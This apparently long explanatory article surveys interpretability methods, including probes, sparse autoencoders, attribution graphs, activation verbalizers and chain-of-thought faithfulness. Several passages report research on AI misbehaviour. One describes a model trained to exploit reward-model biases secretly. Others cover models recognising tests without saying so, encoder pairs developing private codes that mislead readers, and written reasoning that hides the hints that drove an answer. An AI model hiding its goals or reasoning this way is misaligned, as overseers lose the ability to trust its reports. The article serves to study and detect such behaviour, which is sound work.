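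Klein edits the text and measures how the probe's reading changes, which can't show what the model does with the information. A probe reads the model's activations without affecting its answer, whereas a concept bottleneck model computes its decision from its concept scores. To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers have to change the activation and check whether the model's output changes.

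Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech and removed the direction it used from every activation. For a direction *w* of length 1, the calculation is:

- new activation = *h* − (*w* · *h*) *w*

If *h* is (3, 2) and *w* is (1, 0), the new activation is (0, 2). A probe that uses *w* then gets the same result for every text, but another probe may still find the property along a different direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on what was left, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to the part of BERT that predicts words.

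Removing any directions can hurt BERT's accuracy, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right after removing the property | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
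| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT's word predictions depended heavily on part of speech. Removing information about where phrases start did not harm them, even though a probe could decode that information with accuracy well above the 59 percent achieved by guessing. The six properties tested showed no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance to BERT.

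The phrase result needs some care because the input in this test included the word BERT was predicting, which makes the task easy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about the ends of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 percent, while random removal lowered it to 57.3. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer but not at the end.

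A large effect can be just as hard to interpret. Researchers removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-entry activations to erase the grammatical relations between words. BERT's accuracy fell to 7.1 percent, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it to 12.3 percent. When they gave BERT the correct grammatical labels as extra information and retrained its final step, accuracy recovered only to 73.8 percent, so the removal had destroyed more than the grammatical relations.

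*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) keeps the logic of the test but proposes two removal methods intended to be more precise. Evidence that the model uses a property still requires that a probe can find it, that removing it hurts the model's performance more than random removal does, and that restoring it repairs most of the damage.

### Steering towards one concept

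Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its activations instead of removing one. If the model has a separate control for grammar, steering it towards good grammar should affect its judgement of an ungrammatical essay more than steering it towards good vocabulary.

Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, tested this in 25 language models with up to about 10 billion parameters, using 75 answers from an English test for college students in Taiwan. Probes predicted the human examiners' scores from the models' activations. On average, probes on the best layer explained 77 percent of the variation in those scores on the longest task and 43 percent on the shortest.

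To find a direction for each marking criterion, Huang and colleagues had another language model make good answers worse on that criterion only, then subtracted the average activation for the worse answers from the average for the originals. In the two longer tasks, the directions for different criteria were partly separate. The direction for grammar in one task was usually more similar to the direction for grammar in another than to the directions for other criteria.

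Despite this separation, the directions gave almost no independent control over each criterion. Steering with the matching criterion's direction had an advantage of only about 2 percent of the total effect over steering with a different one, and none of the 10 comparisons that the data allowed showed a detectable advantage. The directions apparently share a strong component that raises or lowers the score generally, and the parts specific to grammar or vocabulary have little effect.

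A student could therefore receive a low grammar reading that correctly describes the essay but doesn't explain the model's mark. Each direction came from only 5 to 12 pairs of essays, so small separate effects could have gone undetected. The models also hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and a scoring system built for real exams might behave differently.

### How features get their labels

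A sparse autoencoder calculates its features from an activation *x* in two steps, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, explain:

- feature activations: *f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)
- rebuilt activation: *x*′ = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

*W*₁, *W*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are numbers learned in training. ReLU replaces every negative result with 0, so results of 2, −1 and 0.5 become 2, 0 and 0.5. The rebuilt activation is 2 times the first feature's direction plus 0.5 times the third's, plus the constant *b*₂. Training rewards the network for copying the activation closely and for using few features. Typical versions have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and fewer than 1 percent are active on any one input.

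There are too many features to label by hand, so developers usually give a language model some passages that activate a feature and ask it to describe what the passages have in common. For passages containing "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", it might write "mathematics". Developers then score the label by having a language model use it to separate passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. If the model sorts 18 of 20 passages correctly, the label might score 90 percent.

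Such a score measures how well a label matches the texts that activate the feature. A label like "worried relatives" could score 90 percent even if nothing later in the triage model used the feature, because the scoring model's input doesn't include triage decisions. The score would be the same whether the feature made "immediate" more likely, less likely or had no effect on it.

The score can be a poor guide even to what activates the feature. Kim and colleagues point out that no true label exists to compare with, and that different scoring methods can give the same label different scores. A low score may mean that the feature has no clear meaning, or that the language model described it badly.

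A high score can also miss exceptions. In feature absorption, a feature seems to follow a concept but stays inactive in some arbitrary cases, where another feature is active instead. A feature labelled "shock" could be active for most patients in shock but have a value of 0 for the man with chest pressure. Anyone who concluded from that 0 that the model hadn't detected shock would be wrong.

Kim and colleagues recommend comparing labels from several language models and several scoring methods, and having people review selected features. They acknowledge that agreement may come from biases the language models share. Better labels would still not show that a feature drove a decision.

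### From a truth probe to the features behind it

Tiwari and colleagues removed features from a model to test whether a concept that a probe detects also drives the model's decisions. They gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. A probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's whole direction from one layer changed 18.1 percent of the model's answers, so the direction did affect behaviour.

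They then ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each feature, as measured by the gradient. The top 200 features in the two rankings had only 22 in common, though chance would have produced about 2.

| What they removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
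|---|---|---|
| 16 features chosen by match with the probe and activation strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features that best matched the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features with the highest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features that best matched the probe's direction moved the probe's score much more than the features high in both rankings did, but changed only half as many answers. A developer who named the best-matching features as the reasons for the model's answers would mostly have named the wrong ones.

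The experiment shows that a feature can point the same way as the probe and still matter little because it is rarely or only weakly active, a limit that Tiwari and colleagues also recognise. It doesn't show that this probe measured something the model ignored. The 16 features in the first row were chosen partly for how active they were, so they account for the probe's score on actual statements, and removing them changed almost as many answers as removing the whole direction.

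The label "truth" fits the results of the intervention less well. Among 800 statements, removing 16 features from both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The share of correct answers fell from 40 to 33 percent. Before the removal, the model answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so it was neither lying consistently nor answering honestly. The features clearly pushed the model towards answering "True", but it is less clear whether they did so by representing the truth of each statement.

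The result also varied with the choice of features and statements. When Tiwari and colleagues chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference was smaller than in the main experiment. Features high in both rankings changed 12.2 percent of answers, and features high only in the probe's ranking changed 8.5 percent. These results come mainly from one model, one layer and one task.

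### Tracing features to an output

Removing features one group at a time doesn't show how they combine. For a single input, an attribution graph maps how each feature contributes to later features and to the output. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Contributions are hard to trace through an MLP because its output isn't a simple sum of its inputs. Researchers therefore replace the MLPs with a transcoder, a second network that imitates their output using a small number of active features, and trace the contributions in this substitute model.

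Suppose that, in a graph for the triage note, features for "cold skin" and "low blood pressure" add 0.8 and 1.2 to the activation of a "shock" feature, which then adds 1.5 to the logit for "immediate". The graph shows a possible route from the words to the decision, which a list of active features doesn't.

However, the route runs through the substitute, which only approximates the original model. Palit and colleagues warn that a graph can't show anything the transcoder leaves out or merges into another feature. Sparse autoencoders also lose information. The one in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment rebuilt activations with a normalised error of 0.21, where 0 would be a perfect copy, and a decision could depend on the part it failed to rebuild.

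Earlier graphs, such as those Ameisen and colleagues described in 2025, trace the features that made a particular next word more likely. Palit and colleagues also built graphs that trace the features behind a probe's score. For each text, they compared the two graphs, removed the features found in only one graph or in both, and measured the effects. These are their results for Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters.

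| Features removed | Toxicity: probe score | Toxicity: next token changed | Truthfulness: probe score | Truthfulness: next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the output's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Removing features specific to the toxicity probe cut the probe's score by more than half without changing any next token. Palit and colleagues give the example of a report that quotes an abusive message. The model can represent the abuse and still continue with a harmless word such as "removed". A high toxicity reading would be correct but wouldn't explain why the model produced that word.

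Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and producing an output are separate mechanisms. This conclusion is too strong for truthfulness, because removing the probe's own features changed a quarter of the next tokens. In a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing them had almost no effect on the truthfulness score. The method also makes some separation likely, because it sets aside the features that appear in both graphs before testing the rest. On Gemma, those shared features affected both the probe and the output.

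The graphs may be more useful for checking a probe's label. One of the most informative features for truthfulness responded to the names of cities and countries. That makes sense for a dataset with statements such as "The Capital of France is Berlin", but it suggests part of the "truthfulness" score depends on what a statement is about. The most informative feature for sentiment was active in 87 of 100 cases and about equally strong for positive and negative reviews, so it probably detected reviews rather than opinions. A developer could follow up either finding with edits like Klein's.

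### What an intervention adds and leaves open

Intervening on a feature gives evidence about whether the model uses it, which label scores and probe accuracy cannot provide. If removing the "worried relatives" feature lowers the probability of "immediate" from 0.90 to 0.60 for one patient, that decision depended on whatever the feature carries. This result is about the specific decision that needs explaining, rather than an average over thousands of texts.

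If removing a feature doesn't change the probability, the result is harder to interpret. Another feature may carry the same information, so that removing either one alone has no effect, just as deleting "seizing" had no effect when "unresponsive" was still in the note. This is more likely when a sparse autoencoder splits one concept across several features. Removing both features would reveal the overlap, but only if the tester knows which two to remove.

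Removing more features doesn't always give a clearer result. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the features found in both rankings, the share of changed answers rose to 31 percent with 96 features, then fell to 10 percent with all 126. The last 30 features pushed the answer in the opposite direction, so removing them partly cancelled the effect of removing the others. Someone who tested only the full set would have greatly underestimated the influence of the first 96.

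The tester also has to rule out general damage to the model. In that experiment, the model still answered "True" or "False" every time, and removing random features changed very few answers. Both checks support the result. Counting changed answers can still miss a real influence, because a feature may move a probability from 0.95 to 0.70 without changing the decision. The tester can avoid this by reporting the change in probability.

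A successful intervention doesn't test whether the feature's label is accurate. The feature called "worried relatives" might also respond to any urgent language, in which case removing it would remove both signals. The engineer could check this by making the relatives in the note calm, then making other sentences less urgent, and recording the feature's activation after each edit.

Combining the two kinds of test can show whether the sentence about the family affected the decision through this feature. Suppose deleting the sentence lowers the probability of "immediate" from 0.90 to 0.60. The engineer deletes it again, but sets the feature to the value it had with the full note. If the probability returns to 0.85, most of the sentence's effect can pass through the feature. If it stays near 0.60, restoring the feature isn't enough to bring the effect back, even if the feature was highly active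 and well labeled.

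## Can a model's internal state be put into words that can be checked?

A probe for shock can give a reading only for shock. An engineer who doesn't know in advance what the triage model represents needs a more open-ended tool, such as an activation verbalizer, which is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences.

For the man with chest pressure, a verbalizer might write that the text is an emergency note, that the family is worried and that the model has already settled on "immediate". The engineer can check the claim about the family by reading the note, but not the more interesting claim about the model.

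### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, test a description by turning it back into an activation. They work mainly with the Claude models made by their employer, Anthropic. A natural-language autoencoder consists of a verbalizer and a reconstructor, both of which start as copies of the model under study, called the target model. It works in four steps:

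1. The software takes the target model's activation at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation inserted in place of one token's vector. It writes a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and calculates a vector of the same size as the activation.
4. The software measures the distance between the two vectors.

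The score is the fraction of variance explained:

- score = 1 − (average squared distance from activation to reconstruction) / (average squared distance from activation to the mean activation)

If these averages are 0.15 and 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the mean activation scores 0. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Training starts with examples because an untrained verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. To make these examples, Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guessed which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. In the main stage, the verbalizer writes its own descriptions, and training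 rewards the ones that lead to a close reconstruction. The reconstructor keeps learning from the same descriptions.

The method needs no human labels, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the training objective doesn't require a description to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without the examples, the text became garbled while the score rose. Later versions did much better, and paraphrasing a description, reordering its points or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly.

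### What the descriptions revealed

The best evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses comes from editing them. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The description of its activation at the line break, before it had written the second line, mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme, and about half the time the new rhyme fitted the edited description.

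Adding "mouse" to the description might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when a user asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference. It gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the company's public service.

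Descriptions of a model's internal state can also suggest where to look for the cause of a behavior. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not, a finding that doesn't depend on trusting the verbalizer.

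In another study, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that the model had recognised a test without saying so in writing. They described the model's internal state at 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. This method flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never mentioned a test in writing. It also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing tests. They use the rate to compare conditions and do not treat it as the probability that the model believes it is in a test.

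Many claims in the descriptions were false. A description of a passage about Korean history might name a king the passage never mentions. Claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true than isolated ones. But these checks cover only claims about the input. Nobody has a comparable error rate for claims about what the model was planning or suspecting.

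### A high score with few claims behind it

If a good reconstruction is evidence that a description is true, the reconstruction should get worse when someone changes the description to make it false. Dingeto (2026) tested this in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* by changing one claim at a time. Suppose a description includes the claim that the patient is a man. The auditor changes only "man" to "woman" and runs the reconstructor again. If the score falls from 0.84 to 0.74, the reconstruction depended on the claim, but if the score doesn't change, it is no evidence that the patient is a man.

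Dingeto's score uses the cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction, rescaled so that chance gives 0:

- normalized score = (similarity − chance similarity) / (1 − chance similarity)

A released verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, had an average score of 0.84. Its descriptions contained 1,517 specific claims, and changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only 2.1 percent of cases. The share was 4.2 percent with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6 percent with a threshold of 0.10.

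Larger changes show what the reconstruction does depend on.

| Change to the description | Normalized score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask the content words | 0.04 |

The reconstructor relies on the content words as a group but very little on any single claim. It can apparently place an activation in the right area from the general subject of the text. A nurse who saw 0.84 beside a description would probably take it as support for every sentence in the description.

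Dingeto calls the 2 percent a lower bound because the reconstruction responds weakly even to information that the activation contains. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, a test based on reconstruction recovered that topic only 28 percent of the time. A description may also make the same point twice, so changing one mention could have little effect. One editing tool often rewrote more than the chosen claim, which made the share of claims that seemed to matter about seven times as high. The main audit used a different tool, whose edits were valid 99.3 percent of the time.

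The figure also doesn't measure accuracy, since a claim can be true even if it doesn't affect the reconstruction. But many of the details don't seem to be in the activation. Probes recovered specific facts from single activations only about 6 percent of the time after correction for chance, compared with 18 percent for the general subject. A detail the verbalizer includes may therefore be a guess.

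*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), a project from the MATS research training programme, shows that an autoencoder can score well even when few of the claims in its descriptions are true. The researchers trained one autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way. For another, they told Claude to write false statements in the starting examples. The usual version reached a fraction of variance explained of 0.70, and the other reached 0.68. Another Claude model then judged the claims in their descriptions, giving partial credit. The usual version scored 7.6 percent for truth and the other 0.7 percent.

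The false examples nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may explain much of the result. An autoencoder trained only on each example's final paragraph, which described the last word, still reached 0.67. Training did remove material that was useless for reconstruction. When researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every example, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps.

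The project used one small model and a fifth of the usual training documents. The autoencoder for the much larger Opus 4.6 had a lower reconstruction score, 0.61, but 64 percent of its claims about themes, 28 percent of those about names and 24 percent of those about details were true. The two sets of figures come from different judges and texts, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, they give no reason to use reconstruction scores to judge which autoencoder is more truthful.

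### When false words carry true information

The reconstruction can also depend on a false claim. Dingeto found this in short stories written from a template, where the correct description was always known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The description put her at a market with a mirror but still scored 0.94. Changing "mirror" lowered the score by 0.11 and changing "market" lowered it by 0.10, while changing "Mia", the one true detail, lowered it by only 0.01.

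A false description can still lead to an accurate reconstruction because the verbalizer and the reconstructor are trained together. If the verbalizer writes "mirror" for stories with a compass, the reconstructor can learn to produce the compass activation whenever the text contains "mirror". Training rewards the pair for the accurate reconstruction, even though the description misleads human readers. The two-part classifiers that could signal a decision through the positions of highlighted words had the same problem.

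Dingeto calls such wording a private code and used a second, separately trained reconstructor to detect it. All five ordinary training runs on the artificial stories produced codes. In the affected parts of the descriptions, 53 to 89 percent of the claims changed the score with the original reconstructor, but only 8 to 23 percent did with the second. True claims kept their effect with the second reconstructor.

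Paraphrasing wouldn't necessarily reveal a code that consistently uses a false word, because a paraphrase such as "holding a mirror" still contains the word "mirror". The small losses after paraphrasing in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests are therefore good evidence against codes in word order or phrasing, but weaker evidence against this kind of code. Dingeto didn't find private codes in the released Qwen verbalizer, where missing details seem to be the main problem.

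### Training the target model to be readable

Training the verbalizer to make claims that affect the reconstruction didn't help. It learned to merge and rearrange sentences in ways that improved the measure, while the claim-by-claim audit showed no gain. Dingeto therefore trained the target model instead, with a method called RECAP. During training, small linear classifiers try to predict chosen content from the model's activations, and their errors count against the model:

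- total loss = language-modelling loss + *w* × classifiers' loss

The weight *w* sets how much readable activations count relative to text prediction during training. After training, new probes test whether the content is readable, since the original classifiers could have adapted to the model.

In the artificial stories, the new probes read the chosen content perfectly, newly trained verbalizers described it almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared. Dingeto then tried RECAP on Pythia-160M, a small language model with 160 million parameters, and chose 64 words to keep readable.

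| Measure on Pythia-160M | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of new probes for the chosen words | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Share of the verbalizer's stated words that were true | 6% | 44% |
| AUROC of a probe at separating true from false claims | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Any decline in the model's text prediction was too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the words the verbalizer stated were still false, so the practical gain is that a probe can check them. The probe also caught false claims that Dingeto chose to keep the reconstruction score high.

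The check covers only the chosen words, and words outside the list gained nothing. Most of the improvement disappeared after 250 further training steps without the classifiers, so it has to be maintained. An outside auditor can't apply the method to a finished model, and nobody has tried it on a large one. Dingeto is the paper's only author, and most of the results come from single training runs.

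As with any probe, reading content from an activation doesn't show that the model uses that content. When Dingeto replaced the activation that held it, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

### Does the description add anything to the input?

Any capable language model could conclude from the triage note that the patient is probably in shock. If a verbalizer gives the same conclusion, it may have extracted from the activation only what the note was about. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if it can be accessed from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

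One study tested two older methods of putting a model's activations into words. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a running language model without extra training, and LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations. For comparison, a language model answered the same questions from the original text, without the activations. A typical question was what currency is used in a country named in the text. On six sets of questions with Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the text-only model and LIT each averaged 64 percent correct, and Patchscopes averaged 38 percent. With a second model, Ministral, the text-only model scored 68 percent, LIT 61 percent and Patchscopes 27 percent.

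High accuracy on such questions therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer has extracted any information specific to the target model. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to recover the input text from the activations. Answers based on the recovered text were about as accurate as LIT's on most of the question sets.

A fairer test needs facts that only the target model has learned. Researchers trained a target model on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and games, then asked the verbalizers about those people. Neither got a single attribute right. In another version, the researchers used real-world attributes but shuffled them, so that a person's name no longer hinted at their country or favourite food. LIT's answers fitted the stereotypes suggested by the names better than the facts the target model had learned.

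They also ran the reverse test, teaching the invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the target model. LIT then gave the invented answer between 12 and 45 percent of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers could be lucky guesses, but none of them could have come from the target model.

These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and didn't include natural-language autoencoders. But the same doubt applies to autoencoders because their verbalizers start as copies of the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five of their accuracy tests.

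Their most impressive audit examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained on invented documents about biases in the system that scores its answers, then taught to exploit those biases secretly. An AI agent equipped with an autoencoder could find the cause of this behavior without seeing the training data, because the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned biases in the scoring system and sometimes named the invented study. But the verbalizer that wrote those descriptions was a copy of the same model and had been trained on the same documents. It could have added the connection to the biases itself, even if the activation at that token contained only a recipe with chocolate, one of the supposed biases.

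The discovery is valuable either way to an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned, but it is much weaker evidence about why the model added chocolate to one recipe. The choice of activation made some difference, since the output of an autoencoder for a later layer included particular biases but not the scoring system, although its verbalizer also began as a copy.

Newer verbalizers called activation oracles answer a chosen question about an activation, such as whether the model recognises a test. However, the oracle can guess the answer from the question itself. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed the results by about 10 percent. People outside the companies can investigate some of these problems with the autoencoders for open models on Neuronpedia (2026), a public platform for inspecting models.

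### Words that a model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) uses the Jacobian lens, which measures which words an activation makes the target model more likely to write, either immediately or later. This method doesn't use a second language model as a verbalizer, so it avoids the risk that the verbalizer adds its own knowledge.

For each layer, the software calculates how a tiny change in the activation would change the model's final activations at that token and all later ones. It averages the results over a thousand texts to get a table of numbers, *J*. It then applies this table to the activation *h* and runs the model's normal final step:

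- word scores = softmax(*W* × norm(*Jh*))

Here "norm" rescales the vector before *W*, which converts a final activation into logits, is applied. The output is a ranked list of tokens. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and "introspect deeply", the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The paper uses the term "J-space" for the part of the model's activations that the lens can read. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but performed poorly on complex internal reasoning. In some safety tests the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding directions could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. An engineer can therefore test what the lens shows by swapping the amounts of two words in an activation, leaving the rest unchanged,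 and seeing whether the answer changes. *J-Space* (2026), an article for a general technical audience, reproduces a small example on an open model.

A ranked list makes fewer claims than a paragraph, so less of it can be wrong, but the reader has to do more of the interpretation. "Family" near the top could mean that the family's worry influenced the decision, or only that the model was ready to mention the family. The basic lens finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Because *J* is an average over many texts, it describes what an activation tends to do, which may differ from what it did in this note.

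Anthropic also reports that most of what the model does, including recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space. A quick triage decision might not involve it either. Even if "family" were missing from the list, the sentence about the family could still have led the model to choose "immediate".

### When a model reports on itself

The simplest way to have a model's decision explained in words is to ask the model. A model that triages patients might answer that blood pressure mattered most, and be right only because blood pressure usually matters most in triage. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, therefore ask that a report be accurate and also arise from the process that produced the decision.

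Researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to make choices for fictional characters. A character choosing a hotel, for example, had weights for distance, room size, guest rating, noise and age. The weights were random, so the model couldn't guess them from common sense. During training, it saw which option was correct but not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to state the five weights and compared its answer with the weights implied by its choices.

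The model's choices became accurate earlier in training than its reports did. After 1,000 training steps, the correlation between the model's choices and the secret weights was 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report. Atkinson and colleagues call the correlation between reports and choices faithfulness, but it measures only whether the reports are accurate.

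To look for a shared cause of the model's choices and reports, the researchers trained 32 pairs of adapters (small add-ons to the model), one pair for each new character. One adapter in each pair ran on the early version of the model and the other on the later version. The model made good choices with both adapters, but its reports were accurate only in the later version. The researchers gradually switched each adapter on and used Integrated Gradients to attribute the change in the model's output to the adapter's components. They did this separately for choices and reports, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two lists of attributions.

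| Adapters | Mean similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate reports | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Inaccurate reports | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The researchers found support for this difference by switching on only the components that mattered most for one task and testing the adapter on the other. Adapters with accurate reports needed one-twelfth to one-eighth as many components as the others to recover the same share of their full effect.

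The averages differ clearly, but the scores vary so much that a single one is hard to use. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one in six adapters with accurate reports would score below 0.08, the average for inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues say that their method can separate groups but not individuals, and that a low score is only weak evidence against a report. A model might also report accurately without drawing on the process that produced its decision.

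They consider a high score sufficient evidence that the reports are accurate, which goes further than the experiment allows. Every accurate adapter ran on the later version of the model and every inaccurate one on the early version, so other differences between the two versions could have contributed to the gap. A high score also doesn't show which of the five stated weights are correct. A report could draw on the right components and still get a direction wrong, for instance by describing a preference for quiet hotels as a preference for noisy ones. The score describes how an adapter handles a whole task, so it can't distinguish a good report from a bad one by the same model.

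In the hotel example, an engineer can test a report directly by changing the noise level and seeing whether the choice changes. The similarity score would be most useful for reports that nobody can test this way, but researchers can validate the score only on reports they can check some other way.

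## Is the model's written reasoning a better explanation than a score?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. For the man with chest pressure, a model might write that his blood pressure of 68/40 and cold, clammy skin suggest shock, which needs immediate care. Unlike a probability of 0.896, this chain of thought links the decision to two specific findings.

Written reasoning also needs less interpretation than a probe reading because it consists of sentences, which is why *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "pre-interpreted". Unlike a probe, the reasoning text is part of the model's computation. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the answer can depend on the reasoning before it.

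A model's written reasoning comes before its answer but doesn't necessarily cause it, as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The answer may already be settled when the model starts writing.

A model's account of its method can also differ from what it did. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59. An attribution graph showed features for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60", as well as features for calculating the sum. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school. It gave this account after answering, but reasoning written before an answer can also be plausible and wrong.

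### The hint test

Researchers usually look for unfaithful reasoning by planting a reason and checking whether the model mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Choose one of the other options at random, say C, and add a hint, such as a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
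3. Ask again, and keep the case only if the model switches to C.
4. Check whether the new reasoning mentions the hint.

If 100 answers switch and the reasoning mentions the hint in 30 of them, the faithfulness rate is 30 percent. The switch shows one thing that influenced the answer, as Delaunay's code words did for attributions.

Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter on new questions where it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

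In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested newer models that write long reasoning, giving them the answer as a hint in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in about 39 percent.

Zaman and Srivastava found that three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters mentioned hints even less often. For every type of hint, the reasoning left it out in at least 80 percent of the cases where the model switched its answer, and in close to 100 percent when the hint was in the question's metadata or consisted of black squares beside the suggested answer.

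### The argument that a chain of thought is not an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They set four conditions for counting it as a faithful explanation:

- **Causal relevance:** the individual steps make a difference. If the model gives the same answer after someone replaces a step with its opposite, the step is irrelevant.
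- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion depends on the stated steps and not on something else.
- **Completeness:** the text includes every factor that was critical to the conclusion.
- **Soundness:** the steps follow accepted standards of reasoning, such as logic or the law.

Soundness doesn't fit well with the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues call all four jointly necessary, but they also say soundness isn't strictly required, since a model can reason badly. If faithfulness means an accurate account of what the model did, the written reasoning of a model that reasons badly should be bad too.

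Their example is a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres, so its hypotenuse is 13 and its perimeter is 30. It can illustrate all three failures they collect from earlier studies.

| Failure | Example | What Barez and colleagues think the text is still good for |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | A hint gives the sum as 32, and the model copies it without mentioning the hint | Nothing about the cause, since the text is actively misleading |
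| Silent correction | The model writes that the third side is 16, then uses 13 in the sum | The answer is right, but the written route to it may be wrong |
| Hidden shortcut | The model recalls the answer and also writes out a valid derivation | Useful if someone validates it, because it is incomplete but not false |

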